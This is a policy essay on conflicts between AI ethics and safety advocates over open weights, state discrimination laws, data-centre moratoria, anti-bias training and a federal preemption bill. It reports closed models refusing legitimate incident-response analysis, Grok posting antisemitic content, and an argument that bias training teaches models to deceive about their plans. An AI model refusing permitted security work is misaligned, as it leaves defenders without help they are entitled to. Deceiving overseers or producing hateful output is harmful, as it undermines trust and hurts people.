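Much of the letter is about cheaper products, competition and American leadership. On safety, the signatories admit that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also repeat the argument from 2023 that a wide community of researchers can find and repair weaknesses.

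Mozilla, an organiser of the earlier ethics statements, took the same side again by signing. But this was an industry letter. Most of its backers had business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, and many wanted to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories also included Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. An ethics advocate may want researchers to have open models and still object to much of what Palantir would do with them. Seger and colleagues list government surveillance among the misuses that open weights can make easier.

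Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said that testing should determine whether it does. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei's statement does not rule out such lobbying, because he denied only that Anthropic had sought a ban on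 open-weight models as a whole.

The break-in at Hugging Face gave defenders of open weights their best example. The company announced the attack on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they finished in hours what would normally have taken days, and the analysis sent no stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company.

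OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the agents were its own, which Hugging Face did not know at the time. The attack came from a company that keeps its best weights private, and an open model helped Hugging Face recover. A ban on Chinese models would have made this particular defence harder.

The episode does not show that open weights help defenders overall. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it wrote in its own account that the experience is no argument against safeguards on closed ones. Companies with closed models could also solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams access to models that don't refuse such work. A team that used them would still have to send its stolen passwords to another company, and would need approval before an attack began. An open model avoids both problems, but it is equally available to the attacker.

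The proposals under discussion in July differed so much that judging one harmful gives little reason to judge another harmful. A ban on American use of Chinese models would deprive researchers and small organisations of useful tools while leaving foreign criminals free to download them, so it does badly by both groups' standards. Testing before release is more promising. Most open models would presumably pass, so outsiders would lose access only to those that failed, and the dispute would shift to who sets the tests and how much danger is too much. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's agreement. If only American developers had to pass, Chinese weights would remain available, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese open model is already about three months ahead of the best American one.

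## Present-harm measures that safety advocates have called harmful

Ethics advocates criticize safety advocates' ideas more often than safety advocates criticize theirs, at least in research papers. But some people who worry about extinction have argued that measures against present harms would do damage. Apart from the dispute over open weights, they have objected to laws against algorithmic discrimination, freezes on building data centres, and training that makes models less biased. Companies with money at stake have made similar complaints.

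### Laws against algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination means unjustified worse treatment of a protected group, such as women or disabled people, by an automated system. In May 2024 Colorado's legislature passed the first broad state law against it. The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that contribute to important decisions about a person, such as whether to hire them. The law firm Faegre Drinker and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describe its main requirements:

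- Companies that develop or use ("deploy") such a system must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.
- Deployers must run a programme to manage the risk.
- Deployers must tell people before using the system on them. After an adverse decision, they must give their reasons and let the person correct the data and, where feasible, appeal to a human.
- The state's attorney general enforces the act, and individuals can't sue under it.

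The forum interpreted the act as covering "disparate impact", where a practice hurts one group more than others, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a program recommends interviews for 60 of every 100 male applicants and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women. A woman it turns down can't see this pattern without the totals, because her own rejection could have many causes.

A draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) circulated that autumn. MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors* describes a duty of reasonable care like Colorado's, along with regular impact assessments. The draft also banned some uses, including social scoring and recognising people's emotions without their consent. Violations not fixed within 30 days carried fines of $5,000 to $100,000 each, and consumers affected by a banned use could sue. These details come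 from Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #88*, an issue of his newsletter, in which he often warns about extinction from AI.

Mowshowitz was writing a few weeks after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, and judged that the Texas approach "would be worse than passing no bills at all". That is a harm judgement with a stated alternative. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The draft burdens people who use AI for practical purposes. They would have to write an impact assessment for each high-risk use, and repeat it twice a year and after every substantial modification.
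2. Its definition of a substantial modification is so loose that a change to a chatbot's standing instructions might count.
3. Large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones.
4. The draft does almost nothing about catastrophic risk.
5. It rewards developers for giving up control of their models, because those who publish the weights escape most of the duties.
6. Other states might copy it, so that the country ends up with laws like this one instead of laws like SB 1047.

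The second step is the weakest. Mowshowitz hadn't read the whole draft, but had asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about it and checked the wording of key provisions. Claude's answers supported the claim that the text, as written, would outlaw any practical deployment of AI. Mowshowitz conceded that courts don't usually interpret laws so literally, though some absurd readings have won. Mowshowitz also feared private lawsuits over missing paperwork, but according to the summary in the same article, only people affected by a banned use could sue.

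The worry about small companies has better support. MultiState's *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* reports that some larger technology companies supported Colorado's act, while local firms and smaller start-ups complained about vague duties and compliance costs. One would expect this split if the paperwork costs about the same for a company of any size. Ethics advocates make a similar argument against licensing, but they are concerned about potential rivals to OpenAI, while the businesses threatened by laws like Colorado's are more likely to sell hiring software or AI tutors.

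Mowshowitz is right that the draft did little about catastrophic risk, but that makes it insufficient for safety, not harmful. A law on hiring software does no damage by leaving out biological weapons. The argument that the draft makes AI more dangerous depends on the last two steps.

The exemption for open models was a flaw from a safety advocate's point of view. It applied if the developer took reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the model for high-risk purposes without substantially modifying it. If a new instruction counts as a substantial modification, almost any model qualifies. But the legislature could have corrected the definition of substantial modification and kept the protections against discrimination.

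The sixth step was a prediction, and so far states have moved the other way. The version of TRAIGA that Texas enacted in June 2025 forbids intentionally using AI to discriminate, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) contrasts this higher standard with other states' laws. An employer whose software favoured men two to one would violate the law only if the employer intended to discriminate. Colorado then replaced its own act, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes.

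| Text | Main requirements | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 205 (May 2024) | Reasonable care, risk programmes, notice, reasons, appeals | Colorado replaced it weeks before it was due to take effect |
| Texas, first draft (autumn 2024) | Reasonable care, impact assessments, a list of banned uses | The sponsor filed a revised version in December 2024 |
| Texas HB 149 (June 2025) | No intentional discrimination; information for the attorney general on request | Took effect in January 2026 |
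| Colorado SB 189 (May 2026) | Notice to workers about AI used in hiring, promotion and firing | The governor signed it |

The original Colorado act never took effect, so nobody saw either the paperwork its critics predicted or the protection its supporters wanted. This also makes it hard to test the claim that such laws discredit regulation in general. Mowshowitz feared that the Texas draft would become AI's version of the National Environmental Policy Act, a law meant to protect the environment that critics blame for holding up clean energy. But the public still supported safety rules after Colorado's act passed. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* mentions a poll from autumn 2025 in which 77% of Californians wanted the government to make AI companies test their systems for safety. Voters might have answered differently after years of dealing with consent forms.

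EFF, a group that defends civil liberties online, thought Colorado's act should have been stronger. It valued impact assessments because they make companies look for problems before a victim comes forward, which matters when each victim sees only one rejection. It also wanted individuals to be able to sue, since no agency can investigate every violation. Mowshowitz expected people who hate AI to abuse that right. Under the notice Colorado now requires, applicants learn that software was involved, but not whether it recommends men twice as often as equally qualified women. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates have since warned that federal policy could weaken even the state rules that remain.

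A comparison with "no bills at all" should also count the people the bill would have protected. Mowshowitz says much about the burden on users of AI but little about applicants who lose out on jobs or loans. Someone who prioritizes those applicants could accept every prediction about paperwork and still prefer the bill.

This is only Mowshowitz's judgement of the Texas draft, though parts of the criticism may apply to Colorado's act, which had similar duties. Safety advocates also disagree on the subject. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had joined Encode Justice in asking for checks on discrimination.

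The policy analyst Dean Ball criticised the same laws at greater length. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that regulating the uses of AI leads to "regulatory neuroticism", an official obsession with documenting and assessing. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, also in Hyperdimensional, Ball complained that developers and deployers would have to think in advance about every way their use of AI might affect a protected group. By January 2025 Ball considered the Texas bill far more aggressive than SB 1047 (Foundation for American Innovation, *Texas Plows Ahead*, 2025). Ball objected mainly to the burden on useful AI, so these criticisms don't show that safety advocates consider the laws harmful.

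### Freezes on building data centres

A freeze on data centres limits the supply of computing power for every use, unlike anti-discrimination laws, which regulate how people use AI. In December 2025, more than 200 groups called for such a freeze, according to Common Dreams, and towns or counties in at least 14 states had already imposed their own.

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national data centre moratorium. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* lists the conditions for ending it. Congress would have to pass laws requiring, among other things, government review of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, protection from higher electricity bills, union labour and a community veto over new sites. The bill covers sites where companies develop AI models at scale, and other sites that draw more than 20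 megawatts and deliver at least 20 kilowatts to each rack of computers. Some ordinary cloud computing centres would meet that definition.

States acted sooner than Congress. Maine's legislature passed a data-centre moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In July New York became the first state to impose one. The governor ordered a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. In August the governor of Texas froze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state had completed an audit, Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports.

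Campaigners for a data-centre freeze object mainly to the energy and water that data centres use. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) blames them for increasing demand for fossil fuels and draining water supplies. Common Dreams cites an estimate that about 37% of the gas-fired capacity proposed in the past two years is linked to data centres and AI. Utilities also sometimes charge all their customers, including people who never use AI, for new power lines and other upgrades.

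The labour argument for a freeze is that it would give workers leverage. Sanders's staff projected that automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, according to Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That forecast comes from the office of the bill's sponsor. Stopping construction would not by itself save any particular job, but it would give AI companies that wanted to build again a reason to accept laws protecting workers.

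Sanders also argues for the moratorium on safety grounds. A February statement from his office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, began with land, water and electricity, but the bill's first finding is that experts have warned of catastrophe. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents the moratorium as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Some supporters therefore want the bill because of extinction risk, and others mainly because of their electricity bills.

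Safety advocates were divided over the data-centre moratorium. Four days before the announcement, about 200 people marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the march the largest AI safety protest in US history. Several marchers were delighted to have Sanders as an ally, though the marchers' own demand was for companies to pause if their rivals did too. Another safety advocate opposed a data-centre moratorium as policy but would tolerate parts of one if it strengthened opposition to AI, for example if a county's ban also kept out untested models.

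One safety advocate who shared Sanders's fear of extinction worried in March that a freeze might leave people worse off. Existing data centres would keep running and companies would get more out of them, so even a year without construction might delay frontier AI by only a few months. The public would associate AI safety with left-wing politics and mistaken claims about water, and Republicans would then find it easier to reject more important measures, such as an international treaty against superintelligence. The advocate thought the best outcome might be for the bill to attract attention and fail.

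That argument depends on a political prediction, which the bill's sponsorship makes reasonable. But opposition to data centres has turned out to be bipartisan. In July, according to Truth on the Market, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, with Republicans, Democrats and independents in agreement. In Texas, a Republican governor froze approvals. Republicans may still reject a treaty on superintelligence, but they don't seem to see limits on data centres as a purely left-wing cause.

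Cooperation with the left has caused friction. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers AI and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of extinction was "alienating" to some people in the labour movement. A programmer who feared extinction went to a joint protest in London and disliked the general hostility to big technology companies. Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has used the moratorium as a warning instead of endorsing or attacking it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that if the White House doesn't get its limited regulations, "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

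### Would computing move abroad?

Nat Purser, who works on AI at the consumer group Public Knowledge, argues in Asterisk that a pause on new data centres would lead companies to build in countries with weaker environmental standards. Purser shares many of Sanders's concerns but doesn't clearly belong to either the ethics or the safety camp. Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, but construction in the region continued. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some safety advocates have a further reason to worry about companies building abroad, because they want powerful AI to be built in a country with a free press and many alignment researchers.

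Singapore's experience shows that a small country can't stop a regional boom, but it is weaker evidence about the United States, which is much harder to replace. Purser cites a projection that Middle Eastern capacity will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. According to Linklaters, New York's grid operator alone had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026. Many of the requested projects will never be built, but the Gulf could not quickly absorb everything American companies want to build.

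The Sanders bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries that don't regulate AI sufficiently, so a company couldn't legally escape the freeze by shipping its chips to one of them. Purser objects that the United States would be forcing its labour and environmental priorities on its partners, and that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips. The objection about chips is serious, but a short freeze might end before it mattered.

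A freeze can still slow AI development if companies move only part of the construction abroad. If it prevented 10 gigawatts of American construction and companies built 3 gigawatts abroad instead, the world would have 7 gigawatts less. A safety advocate would have to weigh the time gained against the loss of American control over the 3 gigawatts built abroad. Restricting computing power would slow the training of larger models more than it would slow improvements in the software that turns existing models into agents, because developers can test that software with far less computing power.

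Local freezes are much easier to avoid. One developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles away, Understanding AI reports. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute uses such moves to argue for national action, citing a project that crossed the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. The people at the new site may have fewer protections than those who drove the project away. An ethics advocate might therefore support a national freeze but consider a town's own freeze harmful.

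Brookings argues that moratoria won't slow projects already under way, and that officials need to use the pause to gather data and make companies more open. Purser would rather have Congress give a safety institute the power to evaluate frontier models, which doesn't require stopping construction. Congress could do both, but the bill would end the freeze only after agreement on a long list of subjects, so the freeze could last for years after lawmakers had settled the safety questions.

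The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects on different grounds. It says a moratorium would limit people's access to digital services and harm American competitiveness. A safety advocate who wants to slow AI development could see the harm to competitiveness as part of the moratorium's purpose.

### The dispute over water

Opponents of data centres cite water more often than any other reason in press accounts, according to an analysis cited by Understanding AI. Almost two-thirds of the speakers at a public meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, mentioned it. Many safety advocates think the concern is greatly exaggerated, and they are right, judging by national figures.

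*The AI water issue is fake* (Willison, 2025) quotes the writer Andy Masley's calculation that American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, out of national consumption of about 132 billion. That is roughly 0.2%. Most of those data centres served the ordinary internet, and Masley put AI's share at about 10.5 million gallons a day, the amount used by 25,000 average Americans. That estimate, about 5% of the data-centre total, is out of date, since Asterisk puts AI at about a quarter of data centres' work in 2025.

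Some of the alarm came from a mistake in Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI*, which included water-use figures that were a thousand times too high, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* recounts. Masley, who found the error, argued more broadly in a July 2026 interview, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, that data centres aren't especially resource-intensive.

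However, a large data centre could strain a dry town's water supply even if the industry used almost none of the country's water. *The Hidden Bottleneck of AI Data Centers* (Bazilian and Owens, 2025) describes water as a decisive factor in where companies can build and whether officials approve. People in drought-prone parts of Europe have similar worries. The sensible response is to check the local supply before approving each site, which doesn't require a national freeze.

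Safety advocates who join a campaign based on bad water figures risk their credibility, as the critic of Sanders's plan feared. But the environmental case doesn't depend on water, because data centres also use a great deal of electricity. Households that pay more for power because of them have grounds for complaint whether or not Hao's arithmetic was right.

### Training models against bias

Elon Musk has objected to training models to avoid bias, a practice many ethics advocates support. He claims that it teaches models to lie, and that this is dangerous in a system that might become more powerful than people. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and has said AI could destroy humanity, but he also had a product to promote. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct" and announced a rival called TruthGPT, on the theory that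 an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it.

To reach the conclusion that anti-bias training endangers people, the argument needs several steps:

1. Developers reward a model for answers that avoid offence or unequal treatment.
2. Some of those answers are false, and the model has learned enough to give the true ones.
3. The model therefore learns to deceive people when it expects a reward.
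4. It carries this habit over to other subjects, such as its own abilities and plans.
5. People can't safely control a powerful system that deceives them.

Many safety advocates would accept the last step. The second step is false of much training, though true of some. Suppose a user says that a man and a woman took a mathematics test and asks who did worse. A biased model might answer that the woman did, while a model trained against bias would answer, more honestly, that it can't tell. If the same training made the model deny that men are taller than women on average, Musk would have a point. Much work on discrimination doesn't involve statements. For example, developers may adjust how a program ranks job applicants, which may make the ranking more or less accurate.

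Anthropic's research on reducing bias is relevant to the fourth step because it shows changes spreading from one subject to another. The researchers used "feature steering", which means strengthening or weakening the patterns inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. According to Mowshowitz, they chose 29 features related to social bias and ran two tests of bias, covering 11 types, and two tests of general ability.

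Moderate steering could change the model's bias without damaging its abilities, but strong steering could make it unusable. Unexpectedly, features that seemed to concern gender bias also affected age bias, and steering the model's views on abortion affected its views on immigration. One feature, "Multiple Perspectives", reduced bias on nine social dimensions with a slight loss of ability.

Mowshowitz concluded that a socially desirable distortion makes a model's picture of the world less accurate, but also predicted that steering randomly chosen features would do similar damage, and suggested testing this. If that prediction is right, the damage comes from steering a model strongly in any direction and has little to do with political correctness.

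None of these tests measured lying. Steering also differs from the training Musk complains about because it changes a model's internal activity while it runs, not its weights. The results suggest that attempts to correct one bias can affect others, but they don't show that training a model to treat men and women equally makes it more likely to deceive people about its plans.

In June 2025, Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* reported that Musk wanted to reshape the answers of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter in 2022, said that other companies were already having such conversations and that Musk had merely said so openly. The next month, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) blamed Musk for putting speed before safety.

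The episode doesn't disprove Musk's claim, since a badly made chatbot can be offensive for many reasons. But any developer who adjusts a model's political answers, in any direction, could teach it to say false things. Testing models directly for honesty would detect that, and developers could still train against bias.

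## Federal safety rules in exchange for blocking state laws

Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a federal law that overrides any state laws that conflict with it, or by forbidding states to regulate AI at all. Some people have urged safety advocates to seek a deal that pairs preemption of many state laws with federal rules on catastrophic risk. The preemption would appeal to AI companies, which dislike following different rules in every state, but it would eliminate some laws that ethics advocates want to keep.

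How much power states lose depends on how Congress words the law. A federal floor sets minimum standards and lets states demand more, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further. If Congress doesn't address the question, courts generally strike down only state laws that a company can't obey along with the federal law or that obstruct its purpose.

Earlier attempts at preemption offered safety advocates almost nothing in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating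 laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC may well be right, but state laws are at risk even without a deal. Colorado weakened its act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought over it.

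### The deal proposed in October 2025

In October 2025 the policy analysts Anton Leicht and Dean Ball urged safety advocates to make a deal quickly. The journalist Shakeel Hashim summarised their case in Transformer before attacking it. As Hashim presents it, the argument goes like this:

1. As more voters notice AI, worries about children and jobs will drown out worries about frontier models.
2. The AI industry is also funding super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on election campaigns.
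3. So safety advocates will have less bargaining power later than they have now.
4. They should therefore accept broad preemption in return for federal regulation of frontier AI, even if that means abandoning their allies in other campaigns against the AI industry.

Blocking laws like Colorado's would have been little sacrifice for Ball, who already opposed them, but a real one for the child-safety and labour groups, which had no part in the proposed deal.

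Hashim called the proposal "a terrible idea". He argued that the super PACs were modelled on one from the cryptocurrency industry, and that there was only weak evidence that the cryptocurrency super PAC had swung elections. Supporters of preemption had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time. To win over Democrats, they would have to exempt more and more state laws, and each exemption would lose them Republican votes. Hashim also argued that safety advocates who betrayed their partners would confirm the suspicion that they were in league with industry, and would struggle to find partners again. If other issues were about to draw attention away from frontier safety, as Leicht predicted, safety advocates would need those partners more than ever.

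Hashim instead proposed a federal law on frontier safety that would block state laws only on the subjects it covered. It might include transparency rules, legal authority for the government's AI testing centre and perhaps a testing regime.

So far, Hashim's view of the bargaining has held up better. Voters did pay more attention to AI in 2026, but fear of frontier models grew too, especially after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. Safety advocates who waited soon had better offers than the one Leicht and Ball had wanted them to accept. But Congress hasn't passed any of them, so a supporter of the early deal could still argue that a mediocre law in 2025 would have been better.

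### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that set out the bargain in detail. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the ten-year moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had favoured stricter oversight of AI, agreed to work with him because of Mythos.

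The draft's safety rules cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They are aimed at risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a model that helps make weapons, commits serious crimes without human oversight or escapes control. The main duties are:

- Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks, and follow it.
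- Frontier developers with over $50 million must publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of any risk assessments.
- They must report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours.
- The larger developers must hire a licensed outside organisation to check twice a year that they obey the rules and that their precautions are adequate.

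Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, and both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office that tests AI models, would run the system. Its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to Trahan's office in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the draft.

Under the draft, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a very useful model could be allowed a higher chance of catastrophe than a less useful one.

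In exchange, no state could create or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This block would apply to every AI model, while the federal rules cover only frontier models. Both the block and the federal safety rules would last three years, but the block would start immediately, while developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. For up to a year, then, the largest companies might not have to publish a safety plan under either state or federal law.

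### The line between development and deployment

The draft defines development as what a developer does before releasing a model, such as choosing training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate anything that happens at or after deployment, including how companies offer and use AI products. The draft would also preserve general laws, such as those on civil rights, and allow lawsuits over defective products.

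This would stop states from telling a company how to train a model while letting them tell it what it can sell, but a rule about the product can dictate the training. *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. Bullock expects courts to treat AI laws the same way, looking at what a law makes developers do and not only at its wording. But nobody can be sure, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

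Trahan's office and Bullock agree that the draft would displace the three state laws on frontier safety, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They differ on how much else it would block:

| State law | Subject | Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Blocked | Almost certainly blocked |
| Texas TRAIGA | Includes bans on developing AI for certain harmful purposes | Not on its list of blocked laws | Almost certainly blocked |
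| Colorado SB 189 | Includes notice to workers about AI used in hiring and firing | Not on its list | Almost certainly blocked |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Safety of chatbots for children | Not on its list | Could go either way |

California's AB 2013 is the clearest example of a state law that would be blocked, because it requires a summary of training data, which describes how a company made its model. Trahan's office argues for blocking it because it burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. But the federal reports would not have to describe training data, so even the largest companies could stop telling the public what they had used.

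The Texas act forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Bullock expects these bans to be blocked because they explicitly apply to development. Texas could still punish anyone who distributed or used such a system, so it would mainly lose the ability to act before then.

The notice that Colorado employers give job applicants concerns the use of AI, which the draft leaves to the states. Bullock doesn't explain why the draft would block the whole act. Any duties the act places on developers would be more likely to be blocked than the notice.

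Idaho's law is the hardest case. It regulates the companies that operate chatbots, but Bullock thinks some laws of this kind may be impossible to obey without changing how the model is trained. An operator might instead put a separate filter on the chatbot's answers. The law's survival could therefore depend on whether a judge believes filters work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group run by Brad Carson, rejects this distinction. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, ARI argues that a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't see the training data or change the weights, so only the developer can correct a biased or dangerous model. ARI concludes that states can't solve the problem without the power to regulate developers.

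ARI is right that some protections have to reach the developer, but it goes too far in claiming that the only evidence of discrimination is in developers' records. If a hiring program favours men over equally qualified women, the employer's own records will show it. The state can require the employer to check those records and stop using the program. But the state would lose the power to make the developer fix the program for every employer at once, or to find out why it favours men.

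Uncertainty about which state laws are blocked could do damage even if the courts eventually interpreted the block narrowly. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A court case can easily last for much of a three-year block, so a state might win but be unable to enforce its law when it mattered. A state might also drop its law to avoid the legal expense.

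### Who judged the draft harmful

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Public Citizen's JB Branch called it "a disastrous proposal" and argued that states were the most active in holding AI accountable, and that Congress would take away their tools while promising safeguards that might never arrive. The statement lists harms the draft doesn't address, including discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, AI companions, sexual deepfakes and the market power of a few companies.

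Branch's list supports calling the draft harmful only where the draft would also stop states from acting, which depends on where courts draw the line between development and deployment. Branch also understated the draft's federal safety rules. CAISI would have to write the rules for auditors, but the draft itself contains duties, deadlines and fines. However, none of those duties addresses the harms Branch listed, so people who suffer them would get little or nothing in exchange for the state protections they lost.

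On 18 June more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, in a letter organised by the advocacy group Demand Progress. The signatories included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) quotes their answer to the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The groups wrote that few regulatory bills had passed and that state lawmakers had deliberately made them consistent with one another. They said Congress would be freezing this work "over the fear of a patchwork that has not materialized".

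The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That count includes AI bills of every kind, whereas the campaigners were referring only to those that regulate companies. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but this depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a more convincing example at a debate on 1 December, saying that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Congress could resolve a contradiction like that without blocking state laws on AI training.

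ARI wrote that it would never oppose a federal framework merely for not going far enough. It objected that this framework would turn the current floor on state laws into a ceiling while requiring no particular level of model safety, and called this "a generational mistake".

Bullock, a critic from the AI safety side, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but "net-negative as written". Bullock mostly praised what a federal agency could do and a state can't. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no state agency has explicit power to write detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient. The federal government could set rules on conflicts of interest and take away a bad auditor's licence. It could also require published safety plans to have real content. xAI has been able to comply with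 California's law by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only in general terms.

Bullock also found weaknesses in the federal rules. The draft would protect employees who report a violation of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. The draft also left unclear what would happen to a company whose auditor found its precautions inadequate. Bullock still thought the federal rules were better than none.

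Bullock judged that the preemption clause made the draft harmful overall. Bullock was less concerned about the existing laws it would block than about those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models became more dangerous. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress passed the draft and then did nothing more, the country could be stuck with rules designed for the models of 2026. Bullock's objection is therefore partly about safety, and someone who cared only about catastrophic risk could share it.

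Other safety advocates had similar worries. Bullock wrote that an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly blocked only the frontier safety laws it replaced. This implies that most did not support it as written. One safety group complained that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That is a complaint that the draft was insufficient, not that it was harmful.

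### How much safety would justify the loss?

An invented example shows what a supporter of the draft has to believe. Suppose the blocked state laws would have protected 40,000 people over three years from injuries such as unfairly losing a job or finding a sexual deepfake of themselves online, and that a thousand of these injuries are as bad as one death. Many people would object to any ratio, but a legislator voting on the draft has to weigh the two kinds of harm somehow. At this ratio, losing the protections is as bad as 40 deaths.

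Now suppose that the federal rules are meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people. To break even, they have to save 40 lives on average, so they must lower the chance of the catastrophe over those three years by 40 ÷ 100,000, or 0.04 percentage points. How demanding that is depends on how likely the catastrophe was in the first place:

| Chance of catastrophe without the draft | Cut needed to break even | Share of the risk the draft must remove |
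|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 points | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.04 points | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 points | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 points | Impossible |

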